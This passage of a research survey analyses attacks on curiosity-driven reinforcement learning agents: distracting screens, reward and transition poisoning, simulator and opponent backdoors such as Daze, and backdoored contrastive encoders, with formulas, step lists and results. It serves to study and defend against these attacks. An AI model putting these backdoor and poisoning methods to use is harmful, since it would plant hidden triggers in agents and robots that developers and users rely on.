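*Curiosity-Critic* pays for improvement over the whole of training. It starts from the total reduction in error on everything the agent has visited so far, after every update of the model. When these reductions are added up, the intermediate errors cancel. Each visit then contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error that will remain at the end of training. The agent can't know that final error, so a network called the critic estimates it:

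$$i_t = e_t - \phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the current error and $\phi$ is the critic's estimate. The critic learns from the error that remains just after each update. It only has to learn how hard a place is to predict, which is easier than learning what will happen there. The method assumes that each combination of state and action has a stable level of error that training can't remove.

This paper tested RND in a half-random world, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average prediction error on the learnable half over five runs was 1.86 with the critic, 7.11 with a plain prediction-error bonus and 2.35 with random movement. A critic that was given the true noise level reduced the error to 1.74, so the learned critic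 was close to the best possible. However, an agent rewarded for the improvement from each single update ended at 2.94, worse than random movement. Rewarding progress can therefore fail even against ordinary noise if the agent measures progress badly.

### Asking several models

Conditional information gain (CIG), the method of Joseph and colleagues, uses an ensemble of five models. Models that have seen enough static all predict its average and so agree with one another, while models that lack data on a real part of the world tend to disagree. CIG pays for disagreement on each step of a short imagined plan:

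$$i_t = \log\big(K_t + N - R_t\big).$$

Here $K_t$ is the disagreement at step $t$, $N$ is an estimate of the overall noise, and $R_t$ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already account for. An agent that plans to look at the same puzzling corner fifteen times therefore earns much less than fifteen full bonuses. The derivation assumes that disagreement disappears on pure noise and that the noise is Gaussian and has the same size everywhere.

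Joseph and colleagues tested twelve tasks, five of them with distractors that the agent itself triggers. CIG had the best overall score. In the three MiniGrid tasks with distractors, only CIG and Plan2Explore, an older method that rewards disagreement alone, kept completing a meaningful number of episodes. Most of the resistance to noise therefore seems to come from the ensemble rather than the rest of the formula. The ensemble doesn't protect completely, since Plan2Explore still lost coverage in a four-legged robot's maze when a distractor appeared. CIG also did worse than another method on one MiniGrid task without distractors and on a button puzzle with one.

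### What noise can still do

An attacker who can't attract an agent with static may still be able to use it in other ways. The following attacks are inferences from the formulas, and nobody has tried them on these agents.

Static could repel an aleatoric mapping agent. In Mario and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted twice the predicted variance when computing the curiosity bonus, and allowed the bonus to go below zero. With that setting, the bonus for the pixel of static in the earlier example is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. An attacker could therefore use a flickering screen to keep the tidying robot out of the study.

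Static could shrink the bonus LPM gives for real learning, because the bonus depends on the logarithm of the error over the whole image. Suppose the robot can reduce its error on an ordinary room from 0.01 to 0.0001. The total bonus is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. If a screen in view adds an irreducible error of 1, the total error falls only from 1.01 to 1.0001, and the bonus is about 0.01, even though the robot has learned just as much about the room.

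CIG uses one noise estimate for the whole world, so a noisy screen in one room could weaken the bonus in all the others. With $N = 0.01$, the bonus is about 4.6 higher on a step where the models' predictions disagree strongly ($K_t = 1$) than on one where they agree. If the screen raises $N$ to 1, the difference shrinks to about 0.7. Rescaling the bonus during training might undo some of this weakening.

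### A screen that always has something to teach

Static works poorly against an agent with a noise-resistant curiosity bonus, so an adaptive attacker would show it something learnable instead. Suppose a screen displays a new moving pattern every 100 steps, and the robot's prediction error on each pattern falls steadily from 1 to 0 over those steps. A bonus equal to the improvement in error totals 1 for each pattern, or 0.01 per step, for as long as the attacker supplies new patterns. The robot can learn to predict each pattern, so there is no noise to subtract, but learning the patterns doesn't help it tidy a flat.

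This conclusion is inferred from what the repairs have in common, not tested in an experiment. They all try to separate what an agent can learn from what it can't, but they don't measure whether the knowledge is worth having. The theory behind LPM even favours the attacker, since it says the bonus is positive whenever the model learns something. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's bonus spiked when the agent entered a region it hadn't seen before. That is the right response to a new room, but an attacker would want to trigger it with a new pattern.

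The repairs still make the attack harder. In the earlier comparison, the alternative to the screen was a task reward worth about 0.61. With the same discount factor and a bonus weight of $b$, a screen that pays 0.01 per step for ever is worth $0.01\,b/(1-0.99) = b$. The attacker can improve on this by choosing patterns that the robot learns faster:

| Screen and bonus | Average bonus per step | The screen wins when $b$ exceeds |
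|---|---|---|
| Static, plain prediction error | 1 | 0.006 |
| New pattern every 100 steps, paid by improvement | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| New pattern every 10 steps, paid by improvement | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| New pattern every 100 steps, Curiosity-Critic with its noise estimate at 0 | 0.5 | about 0.01 |

Curiosity-Critic appears in the last row because its bonus counts all the error the agent could still remove, not just the part removed in one step. If the critic correctly predicts that every pattern is fully learnable, it subtracts nothing, and the bonus averages about 0.5. But the critic may be unable to distinguish new patterns from old ones, in which case its estimate would converge to the average error left after each update, and the bonus would fall back to 0.01.

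LPM and aleatoric mapping might resist this screen better than the ideal formula suggests. LPM's second network learns from recent errors, so its prediction could settle at the average error over the whole cycle. The agent would then lose as much reward at the start of each pattern as it gained near the end. Similarly, aleatoric mapping's variance estimate could grow to count an endless supply of new patterns as noise. But the agent might then also ignore a busy kitchen, because it changes all the time too.

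The thresholds in the table matter only if the robot has a task. During its first explorations, it has none, so the screen competes only with whatever else is left to learn. Once the robot knows the flat, it earns almost no bonus from anything else, so even 0.01 per step from the screen is the largest reward available at any bonus weight. The attacker may not need endless new material. If the world model forgets old patterns while it learns new ones, a long loop could earn the robot a bonus again each time it repeats.

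### Limiting what a screen can earn

A designer's best defence is to limit the bonus instead of trying to recognise every useless pattern. One option is to cap the total bonus the robot can get from any one place. Once the robot reaches the cap, new patterns on the screen add no bonus, however many the attacker prepares. The robot would have to identify the place by something the screen can't change, such as the distance its wheels have turned, because with a camera it might mistake each new pattern for a new room. A cap also cuts short the exploration of places where the robot has a lot to learn.

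The designer could instead let the bonus weight decay to zero during training, so that no screen can hold the robot forever. This suits an agent that learns once and then stops, but it suits the tidying robot less well, which has to keep learning in each buyer's home. An attacker who only wants to waste the early part of training would still succeed.

Tying the bonus to the task is the most promising of these options when a task exists. A ready-made rule comes from *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, which needed to stop curiosity from distracting its own attacking agents. The rule multiplies the bonus by

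$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,(J_{k+1}-J_k),$$

where $J_k$ is the agent's task performance after update $k$ and $\eta$ is a step size. When performance drops, $\lambda$ grows and the bonus shrinks. In one navigation task, the rule helped a badly distracted attacker to cut its victim's average score to 0.22, compared with 0.74 without the rule. A curious robot could use the same rule to leave a screen that was hurting its work. But a robot that has never earned a task reward has no performance to lose. Its $J$ stays at zero, the bonus keeps its full weight, and the robot stays at the screen.

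### Testing with an attacker that searches

A proper test of the repairs would extend the one-screen experiment suggested earlier by letting the attacker search automatically for the screen content that does the most damage. The experimenter would repeat the search for each repair, then show the most damaging content to newly trained agents that the attacker hadn't practised on. An ordinary film would be a useful comparison. The experiment could start on the 30 by 30 grid, with the attacker controlling what the random half shows. One run there takes only 35,000 steps, so trying 10,000 candidates would take 350 million. The test should also include agents with a cap, a decaying bonus or a tie to the task, since a repair and a limit may work better together than either does alone.

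Experiments on other kinds of agents show why the search matters. The curiosity-driven attacker in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, called IMAP, made small changes to the victim's inputs. The victims were simulated walking and running robots that had gone through WocaR, a training method meant to make them robust. They were not curious agents, and they had finished learning, so these were evasion attacks. The victims' average returns were:

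| Task | No attack | Random noise | Search without intrinsic reward | Best IMAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,633 | 1,850 | 1,646 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 4,244 | 2,871 | 2,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 5,969 | 4,257 | 3,734 |

Random noise within the same size limit had almost no effect, while IMAP cut returns by 34% to 54%. (The paper's abstract gives this range for four tasks, but its detailed results include WocaR victims in only three.) Most of the damage came from searching for harmful changes to the victim's inputs, and the intrinsic reward added a smaller amount. If curious agents behave similarly, a repair that passes a test with random static could still fail badly against content optimised to attack them. The experiment can't show whether curious agents behave this way, because its attacker altered the victim's inputs directly and the victims had no curiosity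 bonus to exploit.

Curiosity helps attackers most when weaknesses are hard to find. In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, Gong, Yang and colleagues trained attackers to play against fixed victims in two-player games. They gave the attacker an RND bonus computed from a network that estimates how well the victim is doing. In a race between four-legged robots, this raised the attacker's win rate from 3% to 27%. An RND bonus computed from the raw observations raised it to only 10%, so most of the gain came from directing the attacker's curiosity at the victim. In StarCraft II, attackers won 96% of games without the bonus, and adding it made no difference.

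Developers can use such attackers to train stronger agents. *VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated self-driving cars against a curiosity-driven attacker that controlled another vehicle, and the cars crashed less often after training. When Gong and colleagues retrained a victim whose task was to run past a blocker, it avoided defeat in 76% of games against the attacker, up from 18%, but against a normal opponent that rate fell from 55% to 37%. A company could similarly train a curious robot in flats with hostile screens, though the robot might get worse at ordinary exploration.

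## Does training without external rewards remove reward poisoning?

An agent that learns only from its own curiosity receives no external reward, so an attacker has no external reward to falsify. This rules out the most studied attacks, which change the reward directly. It doesn't rule out attacks that change the outcomes of the agent's actions, and two recent attacks of this kind plant backdoors without seeing or altering any reward. An agent without a task also lacks a safety guarantee that the theory of reward poisoning provides for some agents with a task.

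### How much tampering it takes

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) examines how much an attacker must change each reward to control a Q-learning agent. The agent keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It usually picks the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. The attacker sees the whole table and can change each reward by at most $\Delta$.

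Changing the reward by $\Delta$ at every step adds up to $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so in the long run the attacker can raise or lower any value by at most that much. The attacker can make a worse action look best by lowering the best action's value and raising the other's, which closes a gap of up to $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ between them. If every gap is wider than that, the agent eventually learns the right policy despite the attack.

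The paper's example is a row of five squares with a goal worth 1 at the right-hand end and a cost of 0.1 per move. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it stands on the left-most square. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving right from there is worth about 0.14 more than hitting the wall, which leads to these thresholds:

| Threshold | How to compute it | Value in the example | Consequence |
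|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the smallest gap between the best action and the next best | 0.0069 | Below it, the agent learns the right policy |
| $\Delta_2$ | $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap between the best action and the one the attacker wants | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker can't impose the whole target policy |
| $\Delta_3$ | $(1+\gamma)/2$ times that same largest gap | 0.132 | Above it, a fixed attack succeeds |
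| $\Delta_4$ | Found by simulation | 1 | Above it, a fast adaptive attack succeeds |

The theory doesn't determine whether attacks succeed when their limit is between 0.0069 and 0.132. In the experiments, attacks with a limit of 0.1 succeeded, so $\Delta_3$ is higher than it needs to be.

A fixed attack changes the reward for each move by a set rule and waits for the agent to learn the consequences. The agent has to try every action in every state, and if it explores by occasional random moves, it may need a long run of lucky ones to reach a remote state. The waiting time can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attack reads the agent's table and uses rewards to steer the agent to the most distant target state. It teaches the agent the wrong action there, then moves on to the next target without undoing the first. If there are few target states, the time this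 takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on rows of 3 to 12 squares, allowing large changes to the rewards. The time needed grew exponentially with the length of the row for the fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive one.

Attackers who know neither the environment nor the learning algorithm can also succeed if they can attack several agents. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that gives the first agents coin flips as rewards. An efficient learner can't rule out an action until it has evidence against it, and coin flips provide none, so these agents keep exploring and the attacker learns the environment by watching them. The attacker then poisons the rewards of later agents with only slightly more effort than an attacker who knew everything from the start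 would need. A curious agent might let the attacker skip the first stage, because it explores without external rewards. Its exploration might also speed up fixed attacks, which are slow mainly because random moves explore badly.

### Which tasks an attacker can poison

Some tasks resist reward poisoning because of their structure. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives an exact test for linear decision problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. The attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that make it look best:

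$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\theta^\dagger}\ \min_{s,\;a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)}\Big[Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)\Big].$$

The minimum is over the states that the target policy visits. The false weights must stay within a size limit and leave the reward for every target action unchanged. The task is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^* > 0$. The attacker then tampers with the reward only when the agent takes a non-target action, which happens less and less often, so the total tampering grows more slowly than the length of the run.

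Suppose a cleaning robot can clean the hall, which removes one unit of dirt, or the kitchen, which removes two. The attacker wants it to clean the hall. If dirt is the only feature and the reward for cleaning the hall is 0.4, the robot learns to value each unit of dirt removed at 0.4, and so values cleaning the kitchen at 0.8. The attacker can't lower the kitchen's value without also changing the reward for the hall, so $\epsilon^*$ is −0.4. If the kitchen also has a feature of its own, such as a wet floor, the attacker can attach a penalty of 0.5 to it. The robot then values the kitchen at 0.3, less than the hall's 0.4, so the attack works.

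The paper evaluated the test on three simulated control tasks, using linear features learned by a network. The victim adopted the target behaviour in at least 97% of cases where the test predicted that the attack would succeed, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases where the test predicted failure. Retraining the network could produce different features and reverse the prediction for the same task, so the result depends on the features as well as the task. The proof of robustness also relies on one particular learning algorithm, and other algorithms might not resist the attack.

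The new test reproduces $\Delta_3$ as a special case, even though Zhang and colleagues saw attacks succeed below it. The discrepancy may be because they counted only the steps on which the agent did not act as the attacker intended, whereas the newer paper also limits the total amount of tampering.

### Changing where actions lead

An attacker who can't change the rewards may still be able to change the transitions, meaning what happens after each action. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 and another to a reward of 0.6. If the attacker makes the first door lead to an empty room half the time, its average reward falls to 0.5, and the agent learns to take the second.

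Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out when poisoning the transitions succeeds. Their attacker knows the true rewards and transitions but not the agent's algorithm. In the basic method, the attacker redirects unwanted actions towards the state with the worst prospects and leaves the wanted actions alone. Reward poisoning is always possible in their setting if the attacker can make large enough changes, but transition poisoning can fail. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another.

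In a four-state test world, the attacker wanted the agent always to move right. Reward attacks could make that policy better than all other policies by any margin tested, up to 1, but transition attacks could do so only up to 0.85. Both kinds of attack also forced the target policy on an agent that was still learning, and the average size of their changes per step shrank towards zero as long as they didn't alter the rewards or transitions for the target actions. Rakhsha and colleagues tested no defences.

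An attacker may not need to know the victim's algorithm in detail, or even to change the environment. Wu and colleagues describe TEPA, a transition attack developed on a fully visible agent and then transferred to agents whose workings are hidden. How well it transfers depends partly on how much the agents explore. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who makes the agent learn false transitions by randomly swapping the states it observes, which doesn't require knowing the true transitions.

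### A simulator that punishes disobedience

Early backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning relied on altering rewards. TrojDRL (2020) put a coloured patch into the agent's observations and changed the reward to favour the attacker's chosen action whenever the patch appeared. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) adjusted the false rewards during training and proved that the attack succeeds in the limit. This attack needs access to the agent's stored training data, which could require malware on the victim's machine.

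*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need access to rewards. The attacker releases a simulator, a program that imitates the physical world so that developers can train robots cheaply. The simulator receives actions and returns states, but the victim computes the rewards elsewhere, so the attacker can't see them. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's task.

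The attack, called Daze, works as follows:

1. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds a trigger to what the agent observes.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator removes the trigger and carries on as if nothing had happened.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions instead. It also marks the observations during this "dazed" period.

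Random actions are bad for almost any task, so the agent does best by obeying the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the poisoned simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal in the clean environment. The proof assumes that acting randomly is never part of an optimal policy.

They tested Daze on three standard simulated robots and on two tasks of their own, in which a wheeled robot crosses an intersection and a robot waiter carries a ball. For comparison, they adapted the two older attacks to the continuous movements that these robots make. In the three standard tasks, 1% of steps carried a trigger. Attack success means the share of triggers that produced roughly the target action:

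| Task | Daze | TrojDRL, adapted | SleeperNets, adapted | Normal return with Daze | Normal return, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

The older attacks may have done badly partly because they were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions. On four Atari games, where agents have such a list, SleeperNets succeeded every time and Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, with triggers on 0.3% of steps.

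Rathbun and colleagues also moved the poisoned policies onto real robots. When the trigger appeared, the wheeled robot accelerated into a collision, and the waiter robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped its ball. These demonstrations don't provide a success rate over many physical trials, but they show that a backdoor from a simulator can survive the move to real cameras and motors.

No one has tested a defence against Daze. Some existing defences need clean training data for comparison, which a malicious simulator doesn't provide. Developers often vary a simulator's physics and appearance to make agents more robust, and those variations could hide Daze. The paper recommends simulators whose code the developer can inspect, though it warns that inspection can miss things.

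### An opponent that loses on purpose

Suppliers can also plant backdoors through the ready-made opponents that agents train against or the ready-made drivers they train alongside. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the supplied opponent makes only legal moves and usually plays to win. Occasionally it performs a trigger, such as standing still for four steps, and watches what the victim does next. If the victim makes the moves that the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim therefore learns from genuine rewards to make those moves when it sees the trigger.

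They tested the attack in Pong, Boxing and Surround with a trigger probability of 3%, which they describe as poisoning 3% of training experience. The attack's success rate ranged from 31.4% to 91.3%. Victims whose networks had a longer memory were more vulnerable, probably because the reward for obeying arrives some time after the obedient moves. In Boxing, where the success rate was highest, the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 75.1 when the opponent spent 5% of its steps on triggers, and to 13.1 when it spent 30%.

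The attack may be easier to notice than the paper suggests. In one Pong setup, the victim's normal test score was 18.9 without poisoning and 15.3 with it. The supplied opponent also needs extra code that a careful buyer could examine, because it has to track its own score and switch between behaviours, which an ordinary file of network weights can't do.

As a defence, Liu, Cullen and colleagues trained the victim further against normal opponents. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps reduced the attack's success only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and triggers still cut the victim's score from 9.4 to 3.1.

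### What changes for a curious agent

None of these experiments used a curious victim, so the rest of this argument is inferred from the papers' assumptions. Changing the transitions leaves an ordinary agent's reward function as it was, but it changes a curious agent's bonus, because the agent computes that bonus from the transitions.

Transition poisoning is impossible when an agent's total reward is constant. An agent with no task has a constant extrinsic reward of 0, but its curiosity bonus still varies, so an attacker can steer it by changing transitions. For example, if an attacker who controls the simulator rearranges the furniture in the study before every visit and never changes the kitchen, a count-based bonus stays high in the study and fades in the kitchen. This draws the agent to the study even though the attacker has no access to its rewards.

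The safety guarantee for reward changes below $\Delta_1$ also applies to a curious agent with a task, if the designer treats the entire bonus as tampering. The theorem covers any sequence of changes within the limit, including changes that depend on what the agent has learned. If the weighted bonus $\beta i_t$ stays below $\Delta_1$, the agent eventually learns the right policy for its task, however anyone manipulates the bonus. In the row of five squares, a count bonus of at most 1 would be safe with a weight below 0.0069. The designer would have to cap ICM's bonus first, because prediction error has no upper limit.

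The theorem applies only to agents that store their values in a table, and it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the task's real transitions. A bonus this small may also be too weak to make the agent explore. Without a task reward, every gap between actions is zero, which makes $\Delta_1$ zero too. The guarantee then disappears, and even a tiny bonus can determine what the agent does.

The other results, including the fixed attack above $\Delta_3$, the test for linear problems and the transition attack of Rakhsha and colleagues, assume that rewards follow a fixed rule apart from the attacker's changes. Curiosity breaks this assumption because the bonus changes as the agent learns. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) point out in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* that this is true of count, ICM and RND bonuses, so the usual convergence guarantees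 no longer hold. A designer therefore can't rely on a robustness test that used an earlier version of the bonus.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues solve the learning problem by adding the changing quantities, such as visit counts, to the agent's state. The bonus then becomes a fixed function of this larger state. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues and of Rakhsha and colleagues still don't apply, because they require states to recur. Total counts only go up, so the agent never returns to exactly the same larger state. The test for linear problems might still apply if the counts reset after every episode and the bonus fits the linear form.

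A prediction-error bonus can also become fixed on its own, since in a noisy world it settles at the level of the noise. The fixed-reward theorems may then apply again, with the attacker setting the reward by choosing how random each outcome is. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that such a bonus can strongly distort an agent's choices. In its example, an agent can inspect a machine to learn whether its alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. An agent that maximises surprise always chooses the display, at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

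Daze might backfire if the agent is curious. Suppose a robot has four actions that lead to four different places, and the simulator picks one at random. The surprise of the outcome is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, while a familiar step might give a curiosity reward of only 0.01. Being dazed would then reward the robot for disobeying the trigger. An attacker who knew the victim was curious could reverse the scheme, showing it something new when it obeys the trigger and a familiar view when it doesn't. Likewise, a supplied opponent could reward the victim by making unusual moves instead of by losing.

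The agent's forward model might also help expose a malicious simulator. Rathbun and colleagues say that a detector would have to find links between the trigger, the dazed steps and the target action. A forward model's errors should jump during dazed steps. A developer could therefore search the training logs for views after which errors rise unless the agent takes one specific action. For the reversed scheme, the developer would look for views after which one action earns an unusually large bonus. Deliberate variation in the simulator would also cause errors, so the search would probably raise many false alarms.

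## Can a compromised encoder carry an attack into the policy?

The attacks described so far interfere with what an agent experiences while it learns. An attacker can also act earlier, because many agents start from an encoder that someone else trained. If that encoder gives two observations the same representation, a policy that receives only the representation has to treat them alike, whatever it has learned. Whoever controls the encoder therefore controls which situations the policy can tell apart. For example, an encoder that represents a stickered glass door the same way as an open doorway could cause the collision described earlier.

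Researchers have built backdoored encoders that fool image classifiers almost every time. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the same test on a policy trained by reinforcement learning on top of such an encoder. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers and from robots trained by imitation.

### Pulling views together and pushing them apart

Many general-purpose encoders come from contrastive learning. The training program takes an unlabelled image and makes two altered versions of it, called views, for example by random cropping and blurring. It then adjusts the encoder so that views of the same image get similar representations and views of different images get dissimilar ones. In SimCLR, a popular version, the loss for two views $i$ and $j$ of one image is

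$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of view $i$ after a small extra network, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point the same way. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

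A batch of two images gives four views. With $\tau = 0.5$, if a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each view of the other image, the loss is about 0.34. If all three similarities are 0.9, the encoder doesn't separate the two images, and the loss rises to $\log 3$, or about 1.10. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) uses "alignment" for pulling partner views together and "uniformity" for spreading views apart.

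With a contrastive loss, an encoder learns whatever features link two views of the same image, including features that an attacker put there, because nothing in the loss refers to what the image shows. Some reinforcement learning agents use this kind of loss directly. In *CURL* (2020), the encoder learns from a contrastive loss and the agent's value estimates at the same time.

### BadEncoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the first backdoor attack on self-supervised pretrained encoders. The attacker could be the encoder's supplier, or someone who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Either one needs unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the class to imitate, such as a truck, but needs no access to the victim's data or training process.

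The attack has two goals. A classifier built on the altered encoder should label any image that carries the trigger as a truck, and it should work normally on all other images. Jia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a clean encoder on a loss with three terms, then removed each term in turn to see what it contributed:

| What the term encourages | Attack success without it | Accuracy on clean images without it |
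|---|---|---|
| Images with the trigger get a representation like the reference picture's | 9.5% | 76.5% |
| The reference picture keeps its original representation | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| Clean images keep their original representations | 9.1% | 50.1% |
| (All three terms present) | 99.7% | 76.2% |

A classifier built on the clean encoder scored 76.1%, so the complete attack did not reduce accuracy. The third term is meant to hide the attack, but the attack also fails without it, because the classifier then no longer recognises the reference picture as a truck.

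The attack succeeded on 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images across six pairs of datasets. It succeeded on at least 98.9% when Jia and colleagues altered two published encoders, one from Google and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. The attackers couldn't access the 400 million image-text pairs that CLIP had learned from, but they could plant the backdoor with the 50,000 training images of a standard small dataset.

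The attack can fail if the reference picture is poorly chosen. Two other truck photographs gave success rates of only 11.6% and 0.2%, because the victim's classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. Using all three photographs brought the rate back to 99.2%.

Existing defences performed poorly. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger, flagged none of the three backdoored classifiers. MNTD, a detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks, performed at about chance level. PatchGuard, which limits the influence of any small patch, reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but couldn't guarantee a correct label for any image.

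### Poisoning the unlabelled images

An attacker who can't alter an encoder's weights may still be able to upload pictures that end up in its training data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) showed that poisoning works on uncurated image-text collections, where planting examples is more practical than in a carefully checked dataset. Images without text are harder to poison, since the attacker has no caption or label to falsify.

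Attackers usually paste a patch onto pictures of the class they want to imitate, such as dogs. Random crops of such a picture often contain both the patch and part of the dog, so training links the two. Adding the same patch to a picture of a car then moves the car's representation towards those of dogs. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that the encoder has to learn the patch and the dog together for this to work. The loss on poisoned images therefore falls about as fast as on clean ones, so a defender can't identify them by looking for images the encoder learns unusually quickly.

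The attacker may need few images and little knowledge of the encoder. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) assumes that the attacker controls at most about 0.5% of the training data (5,000 images in a million) and knows neither the network's design nor the training method.

However, these attacks are less dependable than their original papers suggest. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, re-tested six of them under common conditions. Two worked only if the attacker knew which task the victim would use the encoder for. The original patch attack had low success rates and depended heavily on image resolution, and another attack depended on both the dataset and the learning method. Only the bi-level and noisy-alignment attacks carried over well to new datasets and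 methods. A person who uploads stickered videos in the hope that a robot company will use them is therefore unlikely to succeed, whereas a supplier who alters the weights can test the attack before publishing them.

### When similarity is the value

In one family of agents, a distorted representation directly distorts the agent's estimate of how good an action is. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a goal $g$ by contrasting outcomes instead of images. One network gives a representation $\phi(s,a)$ of a state and action, and another gives a representation $\psi(g)$ of a possible future state. Training pulls $\phi(s,a)$ towards states that came later in the same run and pushes it away from states picked at random. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that at the optimum

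$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g) = \log Q_g(s,a) - \log p(g).$$

Here $p(g)$ is how common the goal state is in the data, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is the probability of being at the goal at a random future moment, weighted toward nearer moments. The inner product is therefore the logarithm of the value $Q_g(s,a)$, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the action.

Suppose the robot is looking for the laundry basket, which is in the kitchen. Let $\psi(g) = (1, 1)$ and $p(g) = 0.01$:

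| Action | $\phi(s,a)$ | Inner product | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.20 |
| Go to the study | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Go to the study, with a trigger on its door | (2, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.33 |

The trigger adds 2 to the study's inner product, which multiplies its estimated value by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the robot now chooses the study. If the trigger had added 2 to the inner products of both actions, the robot would still choose the kitchen, because only the difference between them matters. An attacker therefore has to change the inner products by different amounts.

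Bastankhah and colleagues used the same effect to draw their goal-conditioned agent to a patch of floor.

An attacker could also create the distortion through the training data. If an open front door makes up 2% of all later views in the recordings, but 60% of the views that follow a yellow sticker, the correct inner product after a sticker is $\log 30$, or about 3.4. The agent would learn to treat stickers as a good route to an open door, without anyone changing a reward or a weight. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has tested it.

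In the algorithm of Eysenbach and colleagues, a separate policy network learns to choose actions with high inner products, so a distorted value estimate harms the policy only during training. After training, an attack has to work on the policy network itself.

### Pushing a representation the wrong way

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ReRoGCRL*, attacked finished goal-conditioned policies through their internal representations. Earlier attacks used the agent's estimated values or actions to decide how to change an observation. These estimates are poor guides when the reward is 0 everywhere except at the goal. The Semi-Contrastive Representation (SCR) attack works without them:

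1. The attacker flips the sign of every number in the observation, the goal or both, to get a situation very unlike the real one.
2. The attacker computes how similar the policy's representation of the real observation is to its representation of the flipped one.
3. Using the network's gradients, the attacker changes the real observation to increase that similarity, moving no number by more than 0.1.

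The attacker needs white-box access to the policy, but not to the network that estimates values. Yin and colleagues used four simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up, pushes, reaches for or slides something. The table shows average returns over five seeds for agents trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm. The last column gives the result under attack after a defence that adds attacked observations to the training data:

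| Task | No attack | Random noise | Best earlier attack | SCR, both flipped | SCR, only state flipped | Attacked after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 14.8 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| Push | 12.8 | 13.6 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| Reach | 29.9 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 27.7 |
| Slide | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

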